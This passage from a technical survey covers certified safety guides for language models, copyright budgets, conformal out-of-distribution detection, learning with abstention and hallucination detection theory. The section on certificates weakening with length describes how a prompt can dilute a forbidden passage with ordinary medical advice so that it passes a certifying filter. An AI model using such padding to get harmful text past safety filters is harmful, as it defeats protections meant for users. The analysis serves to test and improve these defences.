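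The total probability of forbidden texts can even be 100% when each one is extremely unlikely. Suppose a prompt makes the large model choose each of 50 tokens at random from 32 equally likely options, and every resulting text is forbidden. There are 32^50 = 2^250 such texts, each with a probability of 2^−250, which is less than 10^−75. If the guide gives every token a probability of 1/256, the ratio is 8 per token, which just passes the test at k = 3, so the system always produces a forbidden text.

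Large models usually predict the next token with much higher confidence than this, which raises the ratio and leads VALID to reject the reply. But the operator is then relying on VALID as a detector, and the small ε adds little.

We can bound the total directly for replies of N tokens. Let G(F) be the probability that the guide itself writes a forbidden text of that length. Adding up the atomic bounds gives

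total probability of forbidden replies ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(F).

With k = 3, N = 50 and T = 1, keeping the total to at most 1% requires G(F) to be below about 7 × 10^−48, which is too small to confirm by sampling from the guide.

### When the guide is a classifier

PRISM-BC's guide assigns scores to texts but is not a probability distribution over them. The atomic certificate still holds because its derivation requires only that G(y) be positive and not depend on the prompt, so a suitably converted classifier score can serve as G(y).

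The bound on the total does not hold when the guide is a classifier. A language model's probabilities for different texts add up to at most 1, so a language model used as a guide must make most long texts extremely unlikely. A classifier's scores have no such limit. It could give a score of 10^−12 to each of the 2^250 texts in the example, and the sum would be about 10^63. It is also impossible to sample texts from a classifier to find out how often it would write a forbidden one.

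An atomic certificate on its own is also easy to obtain. If a filter blocks a text regardless of the prompt, that text has probability zero for every prompt, so a blocklist provides a perfect domain certificate for the texts on it. Blocking texts that nobody has listed is the difficult part. PRISM-BC's 72.4% at both values of ε is good evidence that the classifier separates the test collections well, but its performance on new forbidden texts still has to be tested, as it would for an uncertified monitor.

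Making a very small certificate even smaller does not necessarily make it more useful. Zhang and colleagues report constriction, which compares the large model's probability with the certificate. For the median forbidden text in one test, constriction is 155 for VALID, 3,217 for PRISM-BC and 14,997 for PRISM-GA. These values must be logarithms, because the value for the pretrained model without fine-tuning is negative, and a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative. PRISM-GA's training objective has no minimum, because it keeps improving as forbidden texts become less likely under the guide, but a text that is 10^155 times rarer than before will never appear.

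### How certificates weaken with length

VALID's test averages the log-ratio over the whole reply, so permitted text can dilute forbidden text. If a prompt makes the large model practically certain to write the earlier 50-token forbidden text, with G(y) = 2^−400, on its own, the log-ratio is 400 and the threshold is 3 × 50 = 150, so VALID rejects it.

Suppose the prompt also asks for 150 tokens of ordinary medical advice first. If the large model gives each of these tokens a probability of 1/2 and the guide gives it 1/4, the advice adds 150 to the log-ratio, bringing it to 550. (This assumes the advice does not change the guide's probability for the forbidden part.) The threshold for 200 tokens is 600, so the reply passes. The certificate for the complete reply is still tiny, at 2^(600 − 700) = 2^−100, because the advice could have taken many forms. Yet the same forbidden passage appears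 practically every time. Testing only on entirely off-topic texts would not reveal this problem.

Emde and colleagues discuss a related attack in which the prompt tells the model to start by copying a string to which the guide assigns a very high probability. They argue that an attacker would struggle to find such a string without access to the guide, and that the guide would still give harmful instructions a very low probability. But an attacker can use ordinary on-topic advice without such a search, and a long enough reply can offset even a very low probability.

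*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) analyzes the same weakness in copyright protection, where a safe model trained without the protected works takes the place of the guide. A certificate limits how far the output distribution can diverge from the safe model's, and this limit, K, is called the budget. The surprisal of a passage is −log of its probability under the safe model. Vijayavallabh proves that a budget of K places no limit on the probability of outputting a passage whose surprisal is K or less.

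Anchored decoding, the main method in the analysis, allows a fixed budget per token, so the total budget grows with the reply's length. The table shows the effect for a typical protected passage of 50 tokens, with a surprisal of about 160 nats, in a reply of up to 200 tokens.

| Budget per token | Budget for 200 tokens | Certified limit on the passage's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | 100 nats | 63% |
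| 3 nats | 600 nats | none |
| 10 nats | 2,000 nats | none |

The developers of anchored decoding use a budget of 3 nats per token. This budget exceeded the surprisal of all 758 protected passages that Vijayavallabh tested. In experiments with models that had memorised protected text, near-verbatim copying began when the budget per token was between 0.88 and 1.17 times the text's surprisal per token, so the threshold at which the budget equals the surprisal is relevant in practice.

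The same reasoning applies to VALID, whose budget is kN + log₂T bits. In the medical advice example, the budget is 600 bits and the forbidden passage has a surprisal of 400 bits, so the certificate does not limit how often the passage appears. When the surprisal exceeds the budget, VALID's certificate is stronger than anchored decoding's because it limits the ratio for every output rather than only an average. With a surprisal of 400 bits and a budget of 200, a certificate like VALID's limits the passage's probability to 2^−200, while a limit on the average would still allow the passage about half the time.

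### A certificate that does not grow

Vijayavallabh also describes a certificate that does not weaken with length. The system draws n complete replies from the safe model and lets any rule choose one of them. It can return a forbidden reply only if at least one of the n draws is forbidden, so

total probability of forbidden replies ≤ n × (probability that the safe model writes one).

This bound applies to the total probability of all forbidden texts, and its multiplier is n instead of 2^(kN). With n = 64, the typical protected passage has a probability of at most about 10^−67.6 at the start of a reply. An operator can also check the bound by sampling from the safe model. If 19,200 draws for a fixed prompt contain no forbidden reply, the selected reply is forbidden at most 1% of the time, with 95% confidence.

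Because every reply comes from the safe model, the system can't answer questions that this model never answers correctly. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, selection scored 19.0%. Anchored decoding scored 61.8%, but only with a budget so large that it simply used the stronger model.

VALID's medical guide could not serve as the safe model because it does not take the prompt as input. Emde and colleagues trained a similar small model to take prompts as input in a toy task of sorting characters, and it produced valid answers 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the larger model. An operator would need a model that is trained only on vetted text and is good enough to answer users' questions. The largest model that passed Vijayavallabh's vetting has 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

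## Tests that work with any network

The bound on replies selected from a safe model holds for any architecture because its proof relies only on counting draws. A similar counting argument can limit the false alarms of any detector. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) works out how much this argument can guarantee in OOD detection. A separate approach from learning theory can limit wrong answers on any test distribution by giving the learner some unlabelled test data and letting it abstain.

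### The conformal p-value

An engineer starts with any score for which high values are suspicious, and sets aside n fresh ID items as a calibration sample. These items must play no part in building the score. The conformal p-value of a new item x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration items that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1),

and the detector flags x if p(x) is at most a chosen level α. Bates and colleagues write the formula for scores whose low values are suspicious, but the argument is the same.

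The guarantee assumes exchangeability. A list of random items is exchangeable if reordering it does not change its probability distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, although each card affects which ones remain. Here, the list consists of the calibration items and one new ID item. The proof takes three steps:

1. By exchangeability, the new item's score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, from highest to lowest (if there are no ties).
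2. If it ranks r-th, then r − 1 calibration items score higher, so its p-value is r/(n + 1).
3. The detector flags it only if r ≤ α(n + 1). At most α(n + 1) of the n + 1 equally likely ranks satisfy this, so the false-alarm rate is at most α.

Ties can only raise the p-value, which makes false alarms rarer.

With 999 calibration scores and α = 5%, the detector flags a query if it ranks among the top 50 of 1,000, so the false-alarm rate is exactly 5%. A service that receives a million ID queries a day would raise about 50,000 false alarms daily. Cutting this to ten a day requires setting α to 0.00001. With n calibration scores, no p-value can be lower than 1/(n + 1), so the detector would need at least 99,999 calibration scores to flag anything.

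### Why a useless score passes

The proof of the conformal guarantee does not involve OOD data, so any ability to detect them comes from the score. Flagging 5% of items at random would also satisfy the guarantee. So would using perplexity as the score for the BBC-trained summariser, even though it was worse than chance at detecting OOD inputs there.

The 5% is also an average over ID queries. Suppose 90% of queries are in English and 10% are in Welsh. If 1% of the English queries and 41% of the Welsh queries raise false alarms, the overall rate is still 5%. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the threshold to the prompt to even out such differences when detecting a model's false statements, and keeps the overall guarantee.

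Exchangeability can fail too. News articles from an election campaign are not exchangeable with a calibration sample from a quiet summer, and their false-alarm rate could be far above 5%. *ConfHit* (2026) notes that extensions exist for inputs whose distribution has changed, but these require an estimate of how much more or less common each input has become.

### The luck of the calibration sample

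The proof averages over calibration samples as well as new items, but an engineer usually keeps using one calibration sample. Bates and colleagues use an earlier result for this case. If the scores have a continuous distribution, the real false-alarm rate varies from one calibration sample to another, following a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down.

For 999 calibration items and α = 5%, the false-alarm rate follows a Beta(50, 950) distribution across calibration sets, so it has about a 95% chance of falling between 3.7% and 6.4%. An unlucky engineer could therefore get 64,000 false alarms a day instead of 50,000, and the excess would not even out over time. Flagging only the top 41 ranks instead of the top 50 protects against this by giving 90% confidence that the real rate is at most 5%.

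That correction works for a single level chosen in advance. Bates and colleagues also construct adjusted p-values that are valid at every level at once, with a chosen confidence. With 1,000 calibration items and 90% confidence, one version of the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, but it lets the engineer choose the threshold after looking at the calibration scores.

### Testing many items at once

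The false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged items that are really ID, matters to people who review the flags. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a standard way to control it. Given the p-values of m items, the procedure finds the largest r for which at least r p-values are no higher than rα/m, and flags the items with those p-values.

Suppose there are 1,000 queries, α is 10% and the calibration sample has 999 items. The lowest possible p-value is 0.001, and rα/m reaches 0.001 only at r = 10. The procedure therefore flags at least ten queries or none, and a single OOD query would always go unnoticed. Catching one would take at least 9,999 calibration items.

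The p-values in a batch are dependent because they share a calibration sample. If the scores in that sample happen to be low, every new item looks more suspicious. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still keeps the false discovery rate at or below α, on average over calibration samples.

Fisher's combination test raises too many false alarms because the p-values are dependent. It adds up the logarithms of the p-values to test whether a whole batch is ID, so small errors that the p-values share also add up. In large samples with three test items per calibration item, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% becomes an actual rate of 20.5%. For the worst tenth of calibration samples, the actual rate is at least 71.7%. Bates and colleagues derive a corrected version of the test.

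### Conformal tests on language models

In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a conformal threshold to reject requests that a language-model service does not support, before the model starts answering. Their main score comes from a linear classifier applied to the model's internal vector for the last token of the request. They train the classifier on ID requests and a development set of OOD requests, choose the layer that best separates the two, and set the threshold from ID requests alone. For comparison, they score the same vectors by Mahalanobis distance.

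| Calibrated on | New inputs | Linear: AUROC | Linear: flagged | Mahalanobis: AUROC | Mahalanobis: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Translation texts | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Travel requests | Banking requests | 0.98 | 94% | 0.99 | 92% |
| Newsgroup posts | Texts from a logic task | 0.75 | 40% | 0.84 | 0% |
| 38 types of banking request | 39 other types | 0.45 | 4% | 0.70 | 18% |
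| 38 types of banking request | Paraphrases of the same types | 0.60 | 13% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Film reviews | More film reviews | 0.50 | 6% | 0.50 | 5% |

The false-alarm rate on new film reviews was about 5%, but the linear score's detection rate ranged from 100% down to 4%, which is no better than random flagging. The linear score's performance depends heavily on the set-up, since it had an AUROC of 0.958 on banking requests in a separate comparison with Llama-2-7B. The newsgroup test shows the risk of relying on AUROC, because Mahalanobis distance had the higher AUROC but flagged nothing at the conformal threshold.

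The paraphrases are supported requests that a language model reworded, so the service should answer them. Mahalanobis distance rejected every one. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the reworded requests are not exchangeable with the originals. But if customers began writing their messages with AI, the operator's false-alarm rate would be 100%.

SCOPE also tests whether a stream of requests has changed, using a running number E that starts at 1. For example, if the baseline false-alarm rate is 5% and the assumed flag rate after a change is 50%, each flagged request multiplies E by 0.5/0.05 = 10 and each accepted one multiplies it by 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53. On ID requests, E does not grow on average, since 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.53 is about 1. The probability that E ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. This bound holds only if the real false-alarm rate is no higher than the baseline, which a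 single calibration sample does not ensure.

Other recent work applies the same tools to a model's outputs. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) calibrates on prompts that do not lead the model to invent facts, and bounds the share of sound answers that the detector flags. *ConformalGuard* (2026) controls false positives in language-model classifiers and is tested on public collections of phishing and spam.

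*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) instead calibrates on hallucinated answers, which gives a lower bound on the share of such answers that the detector catches. The same method would work for OOD inputs, but only if they are exchangeable with the OOD inputs used for calibration, so calibrating on recipes gives no guarantee for CNN articles.

### Learning with test data and the right to abstain

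Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, change both what the learner receives and what it has to achieve. Let P be the training distribution and Q the test distribution. The learner receives n labelled items from P and n unlabelled items from Q. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs that h will answer, and it abstains on all other inputs. In PQ learning, two rates must be small:

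- the share of items from Q that h answers wrongly;
- the share of items from P on which the learner abstains.

Q can be any distribution. OOD detection is not learnable in general from ID data alone, but here the learner also sees unlabelled test inputs, and it may answer an OOD input if the answer is correct. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) credits Goldwasser and colleagues with proving that the unlabelled test inputs are necessary.

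Suppose the right label for a number is "yes" inside an unknown interval and "no" outside it. If the training data label 1 and 8 "no" and 3 and 5 "yes", the interval must start between 1 and 3 and end between 5 and 8. A learner that abstains in those two gaps makes no errors.

If every training item has the label "no", the interval could lie inside any gap between training items. The learner can answer "no" everywhere except in gaps that contain more than, say, ten test items, where it abstains. Because the interval lies inside a single gap, the learner makes at most ten errors on the test sample. It needs the test items to determine where to abstain.

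PQ learning does not directly limit how often the learner abstains on the test distribution Q, but that rate is at most the abstention rate on the training distribution P plus the total variation distance between P and Q. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap, so the learner may abstain on every test input when all of them are new.

### Rejectron

The algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, Rejectron, searches for plausible classifiers that contradict its own:

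1. It trains a classifier h that makes no errors on the training items.
2. It looks for a competitor from the same class that agrees with h on every training item but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test items as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test sample, it abstains from now on wherever they disagree, and goes back to step 2. Otherwise it stops.

Each round removes more than a share ε of the test items, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

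The proof assumes that the true labelling rule f belongs to the class and is the same for P and Q. Then f is a possible competitor, because it agrees with h on every training item. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the test items that the learner still answers, the algorithm could have chosen f and would not have stopped. The competitors never disagree with h on a training item, so the learner abstains on no training items. If the class is simple enough, the learner will therefore seldom abstain on new items from P.

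Simple here means having a low VC dimension (the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way). For intervals it is 2, because an interval can't contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. For linear classifiers with k features it is k + 1. With VC dimension d and probability at least 1 − δ, the abstention rate on P is at most ε* and the error rate on Q is at most 2ε*, where

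ε* = √(8d × ln(2n) / n) + 8 × ln(16/δ) / n.

For intervals and δ = 0.01, about 79,000 labelled and 79,000 unlabelled items bring ε* down to 5%, which limits errors to 10%. A nearly identical bound holds for a fixed test set, even if an adversary who knows h chooses every item in it. This guarantee is much broader than those of GOOD and ProoD, which allow each test image to change only within a small pixel box.

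Better analysis can't improve the bound by much. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for every d, there is a class for which the error and abstention rates add up to at least a constant times √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled test data. When labels are imperfect and the best classifier in the class has an error rate of up to η on both distributions, no method can guarantee that the error and abstention rates both stay below √(η/8), which is 5% for η = 2%.

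An experiment on handwriting tested a simplified version of the method. It used a classifier trained on eight lower-case letters and a test set in which half the items were slightly altered copies of one misclassified example of each letter. SelectiveNet, a network that can abstain but does not use test data, had an error rate of 77% on this set. The simplified method trains a second classifier to tell training items from test items and abstains on those that look like test items. At a suitable threshold, it made few errors and seldom abstained on ordinary letters. The theorem does not cover the simplified method, because it ran for only one round.

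### Rejecting a whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, give the learner a coarser choice, known as TDS learning. It receives the same kinds of data but either rejects the entire test set or accepts it and returns a classifier. Two conditions must hold with high probability:

- Soundness: if the learner accepts, the classifier's error rate on the test distribution is at most ε.
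- Completeness: if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

The learner may reject a test set even if its differences from the training data are harmless. Soundness requires the labelling rule to stay the same but assumes nothing about the test inputs. If no function in the class fits both datasets perfectly, the error bound grows with λ, the lowest sum of training and test error that a single function in the class achieves. Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable, and measuring λ requires test labels.

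Their most general method compares moments, which are averages of products of features, such as the average of x₁²x₃. The learner rejects the test set if any moment up to a fixed degree differs clearly from its value in the training data. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and predicts each test label from the polynomial's sign.

The method works when two polynomials of low degree sandwich the true function f, so that

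p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every x,

and the average squared gap between them is small in training. The squared gap is itself a polynomial, so its average is a weighted sum of moments. If the moments match, the gap is also small on the test data, and a polynomial that fits f in training must fit it there too. The cost is the number of moments. With 768 features, there are about 15 billion up to degree 4.

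A quicker test works for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. The training data fix the boundary so precisely that only the labels of inputs very close to it remain uncertain, and the learner checks that few test inputs are that close.

### Which functions, and which training data

Later papers extend the list of functions. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first efficient TDS algorithms for neural networks. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) returns to PQ learning, where the learner abstains on individual inputs. Its algorithm needs only the average gap between the sandwiching polynomials to be small, not the average squared gap. The algorithm repeatedly searches for a polynomial that takes large values much more often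 on test inputs than on training inputs with the same predicted label, and abstains on inputs where that polynomial is large.

In the table, d is the number of features and ε is the permitted error. Log-concave distributions are a family of single-peaked distributions that includes the Gaussian. A DNF formula is a rule such as "(A and B) or (C and not D)". The last two rows are for fixed error and abstention rates.

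| Functions | Training inputs | Learner rejects | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, boundary through the origin | Log-concave, standardised | Whole test set | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Linear, any boundary | Gaussian | Whole test set | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
| Decision trees of size s | Independent fair coin flips | Whole test set | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units | Bounded | Whole test set | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
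| A single rectified unit | Bounded | Whole test set | Polynomial in d, times 2^O(1/ε) |
| Combinations of a fixed number of linear classifiers | Log-concave, standardised | Single inputs | Polynomial in d |
| DNF formulas of size s | Independent fair coin flips | Single inputs | d^O(log² s) |

For DNF formulas, the best earlier exponent grew roughly as √s instead of log² s. The results for bounded inputs also require that polynomials of the inputs not take extreme values too often.

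Some functions are much harder to learn when the distribution may shift. For convex regions and Gaussian inputs with d features, ordinary learning to a fixed accuracy takes roughly 2^√d steps, but Klivans and colleagues prove that any TDS learner needs a number of steps exponential in d. Ignoring constants, for 100 features this is 2^10 steps for ordinary learning and 2^100 for TDS learning.

Every row of the table makes an assumption about the training inputs. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) explains why such assumptions are hard to avoid. It proves that, without assumptions about the training inputs, an efficient TDS learner for a class can be turned into an efficient PQ learner. If the TDS learner accepts, its classifier already meets the PQ conditions. If it rejects, it has distinguished a training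 sample from a test sample, so it can also be used to distinguish single training items from single test items slightly better than chance. Repeating this on smaller and smaller regions of the input space amplifies the advantage until the PQ learner can identify the regions that contain almost only test items, where it abstains.

PQ learning was already known to be hard without such assumptions, even for linear classifiers, so TDS learning is too. An efficient algorithm would also solve the decades-old open problem of learning DNF formulas from arbitrary data. Klivans, Patel and colleagues avoided this difficulty for linear classifiers by letting the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the test set. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies abstention to imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert.

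### Why the bounds are weak for large networks

The PQ theorem applies to any class of classifiers, including the transformers of a given size, but its bound depends on the class's VC dimension, d. For deep networks with rectified activations, d is typically at least about as large as the number of weights. If d is 8 billion, roughly the number of parameters in Llama-3.1-8B, the bound on the error rate stays above 100% until n reaches about 8 × 10^12 labelled items. Lowering the bound to 10% takes about 9 × 10^14 items.

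With fewer items, a network that large could fit almost any labels in Rejectron's second step, so some competitor would agree with h on every training item and disagree with it on every test item. The learner would then abstain on the whole test sample, including any ID items in it. The theorem also requires finding the exact best competitor, which Klivans, Patel and colleagues note is NP-hard even for very simple classes.

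The TDS algorithms for neural networks do not depend on VC dimension, but their running time becomes impossible instead. For a network with general Lipschitz activations, k units in its first hidden layer and depth t, the time for bounded inputs grows roughly as

2^(k√k × 2^(t−1) / ε).

With 1,000 units, a depth of 3 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is about 1.3 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. These algorithms also fit their own polynomial to the data and do not certify an already trained network. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024) separates testing from training so that an operator could check a ready-made model quickly, but its fast result is for intersections of linear classifiers. None of these results covers models that generate text.

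Rejectron could more realistically be applied to a linear classifier whose input is a frozen network's internal vector. With 768 features, d is 769, and Rejectron's bound reaches 10% errors and 5% abstentions at about 45 million labelled items and as many unlabelled ones. The theorem would still hold only if one linear rule on those features gives the right label for every input, including inputs unlike anything in the network's training data.

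## Telling invalid text from valid examples

VALID's guide can usually recognise medical text, but a false medical claim may still pass because it is on topic. Catching it requires a detector that can distinguish valid outputs from invalid ones. Learning theory frames this problem in terms of languages, where a language is any set of valid strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English, the programs that compile or the true statements about medicine. A hallucination is then any output outside the set. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) also divides plausible strings into valid ones and errors, and its analysis does not depend on transformers.

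Here, valid text serves as the ID sample. The impossibility theorems for learning from ID data concern detectors that must work after a finite sample. The theory of languages sets a weaker requirement, since the learner receives examples forever and only has to be right from some point on.

### Identifying a language and generating from it

Mark Gold introduced the basic game in 1967. An adversary picks a target language from a list of candidates that the learner knows, then reveals the language's strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses which candidate is the target. It identifies the language in the limit if all its guesses are right from some step on. The learner sees only valid strings and gets no feedback on its guesses.

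A small family of languages adapted from *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) shows how a learner can fail to tell invalid text from valid examples. The strings are integers. For every integer a, one candidate language is the half-line H(a), which contains a and all larger integers. If these were the only candidates, the learner could guess the half-line that starts at the smallest integer seen so far, and it would be right once the true starting point had appeared. But the family also includes the set of all integers.

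Suppose a learner could identify every language in this larger family. The adversary shows it 0, 1, 2 and so on. If this continued forever, the target would be H(0), so the learner must eventually guess H(0). The adversary then shows −1 and continues upwards from where it stopped. By the same reasoning, the learner must eventually guess H(−1), after which the adversary shows −2, and so on. Over the whole infinite sequence, the adversary shows every integer, so the target is the set of all integers, but the learner wrongly guesses a half-line infinitely many times.

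In 1980, Dana Angluin showed that a family is identifiable exactly when every candidate has what *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) calls a tell-tale, a finite set of its strings that no strictly smaller candidate contains. The number 5 alone is a tell-tale for H(5). The set of all integers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of integers also fits inside a half-line. Few natural families meet Angluin's condition, and even the regular languages, which a machine with finitely many states can recognise, do not.

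Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept the game but changed the learner's task. The learner must output a new string at each step, and from some step on all its outputs must belong to the target. This is easy for the family made up of the half-lines and the set of all integers. The learner outputs the largest number so far plus one, which belongs to every candidate that fits the examples, so it is right from the first example onwards, although it may never identify the target.

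They prove that generation is possible for every countable list of languages, meaning one whose members can be numbered first, second, third and so on. Generating from the first candidate that fits the examples can fail, because a candidate that contains the whole target and more will never conflict with an example. If the set of all integers comes first on the list and the target is H(0), which has no negative numbers, the learner could output negative numbers forever.

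Their solution uses critical languages. A candidate is critical if it fits the examples and lies inside every earlier candidate that also fits. At step t, the learner generates from the last critical language among the first t candidates. The proof has three steps:

1. Any candidate listed before the target that does not contain the whole target lacks one of its strings. When that string appears, the candidate drops out.
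2. Only finitely many candidates come before the target. Once all of those have dropped out, every earlier candidate that remains contains the target, so the target is critical from then on.
3. Any later critical language must lie inside the target, so its strings are valid.

Suppose the list begins with the set of all integers, followed by H(0), H(10) and H(20), and the first four examples are 12, 15, 18 and 25. The examples rule out H(20), and the other three sets are critical. The learner outputs a new number from H(10), which is valid whichever of the three is the target.

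This caution may lead the learner to generate from an ever narrower part of the target. The learner also cannot determine when its errors have stopped, so the theorem does not provide a way to check output.

### Can a detector learn from valid text alone?

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, turn detection into a similar game. The adversary picks the target and a set G, which represents a language model's possible outputs. At each step, the detector receives one more valid string and may ask finitely many questions of the form "Is this string in G?" It then reports whether G contains any invalid string. The detector detects hallucinations in the limit if, for every target in the family, every order of examples and every G, its reports are right from some step on.

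No detector that sees only valid examples can succeed on the family made up of the set of all integers and every half-line H(i), the integers from i upward. Suppose the model's output set G is all integers, so the model hallucinates if the target is a half-line but not if the target is all integers. An adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the detector reports hallucinations, which it must eventually do because the target could be H(0). The adversary then shows −1 and continues upward from where it stopped until the next report, and repeats this with −2, −3 and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so the target is all integers and the detector has wrongly reported hallucinations infinitely many times.

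Karbasi and colleagues prove that a countable family allows detection in the limit if and only if it is identifiable in the limit. They prove each direction by converting an algorithm for one task into an algorithm for the other.

An identifier can serve as a detector. At step t, the detector takes the identifier's current guess and checks the first t strings in a list of all possible strings. It reports hallucinations if any of these strings is in G but not in the guessed language. Once the guess is right and the search has reached the model's first error, if there is one, the report stays right.

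More surprisingly, a learner can also use the detector to identify the target. The learner takes the first t candidates and discards those that don't fit the examples. It then runs the detector on each remaining candidate, as if that candidate were the output of a language model, and guesses the first one that the detector accepts. Candidates that lack a string of the target eventually fail to fit the examples. Candidates that contain the whole target plus other strings count as hallucinating, so the detector eventually rejects them. The target passes both tests, and only finitely many candidates come before it, so the guess eventually becomes correct and stays correct.

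Karbasi and colleagues conclude that detection from correct examples alone is "typically impossible", because so few families are identifiable. How far this applies to real text depends on which candidates a detector's builder has to consider. Detection is possible for some infinite families. If the candidates are the positive multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, the smallest example seen eventually identifies the target. They mistakenly claim that no detector exists for this family.

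Their formal model leaves out prompts and assumes that the training data contain no errors and that every statement is clearly valid or invalid. They argue that real detection can only be harder. The definition of G, the set of outputs attributed to the language model, also matters. A softmax gives every token some probability, so an ordinary language model can in principle output any string. If G includes all these strings, the model hallucinates under every target except the set of all strings. If the builder can rule out that one target, a detector that always reports hallucinations is always right. The theorem is more relevant to real models if G contains only the outputs above some probability, or those that remain after filtering.

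### What labelled errors add

In a second version of the game, the adversary lists every possible string and correctly labels each one as valid or invalid. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection in the limit is then possible for every countable family. The detector reports hallucinations as soon as a string in G is labelled invalid. Any error the model can make eventually appears with its label, so the detector reports hallucinations for every model that can make an error and for no others.

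Karbasi and colleagues take this result as theoretical support for training with human feedback, but the support is weak. The detector in the proof never uses the list of candidates. It is a blocklist that grows until it contains every invalid string, and it recognises an error only after an expert has labelled that string. If the target is H(0) and the model's only error is −1,000,000, the detector will classify the model as error-free until −1,000,000 appears among the labelled examples. A useful detector would have to recognise errors that nobody has labelled, which the theorem does not address. Karbasi and colleagues also call labelled errors "fundamentally necessary", although they leave open whether other kinds of feedback would be enough.

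The work above does not establish how many labelled errors a detector needs, but there are answers for verifiers, which check a chain of reasoning and point out the first faulty step. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives sufficient sample sizes for learning from labelled chains when the class of verifiers is finite or has a finite VC dimension. These guarantees apply to problems like those in training. The paper also studies verifiers that learn only from correct chains and must never accept a faulty one. Such verifiers are learnable if the number of possible reasoning steps is finite. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) counts the mistake of placing the first fault too late separately from that of placing it too early.

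### What "in the limit" leaves out

Neither detection theorem gives an error rate, a sample size or a running time. A detector may be wrong for a finite period of any length, and nobody can tell when that period has ended.

Without such limits, some hard problems become trivial. If a chatbot's replies have at most 1,000 tokens, only finitely many are possible, so a lookup table that accepts only the replies already shown is eventually right for any family. The impossibility theorem therefore requires an infinite set of strings. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 replies of 1,000 tokens, so in practice the table would never be complete.

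No fixed number of valid examples is enough to guarantee identifying the target language, even with only two candidates. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of a target that contains either all strings or only those of even length. Any number of even-length examples fits both, so a detector that has seen only these can't determine whether a model's odd-length outputs are errors. If the examples are random and a share q of them have odd length, the chance of seeing no odd-length string in n examples is (1 − q)^n. This chance falls exponentially with n, which *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* describes as the best possible rate in general for identifiable families. But reducing it to 5% takes about 3,000 examples if q is one in a thousand and 3 billion if q is one in a billion, and the detector's builder doesn't know q.

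Generation can also need an impractical number of examples. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning*, study how many examples are enough for a finite family of languages, whichever language is the target and whatever order the examples come in. If two languages have exactly 1,000 strings in common, a learner that has seen only those strings can't tell which new ones are valid, so it needs at least 1,001 examples. For two context-free languages, the kind that describes nested brackets, no algorithm can compute a sufficient number from their grammars. The proof uses pairs of grammars that share 2^t strings if a given computer program stops after t steps. A sufficient number must exceed that overlap, so computing one would make it possible to decide whether the program ever stops, which no algorithm can do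 in general.

For regular languages, the number of examples needed is computable but enormous. For three languages over a two-letter alphabet, each recognised by a ten-state machine, the general upper limit is 2^1000 examples. Arenas and colleagues also construct families for which the number needed grows almost as fast as this limit.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026), a more recent refinement that covers only generation, lets the learner make errors for ever as long as their share of the steps stays low. For example, a learner that errs at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes infinitely many errors, but they account for only 1% of the first 10,000 steps and an ever smaller share after that. Allowing this makes no difference for countable families, where the number of errors can already be finite, but it does for some larger families. Panigrahi and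 colleagues prove that, for every rate above zero, some family can be generated at that error rate but not at any lower one. Karbasi and colleagues suggest a similar relaxation for detectors, which would only have to report whether the density of hallucinations exceeds a threshold, but leave it as an open problem.

### Certifying a network from examples

An engineer might hope to test a trained detector on enough labelled examples to confirm that it is right about every string. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) studies how many examples this takes. A certificate for a target function is a set of labelled inputs that rules out every other function in a given class, so any network in the class that gets all of these examples right is right on every possible input.

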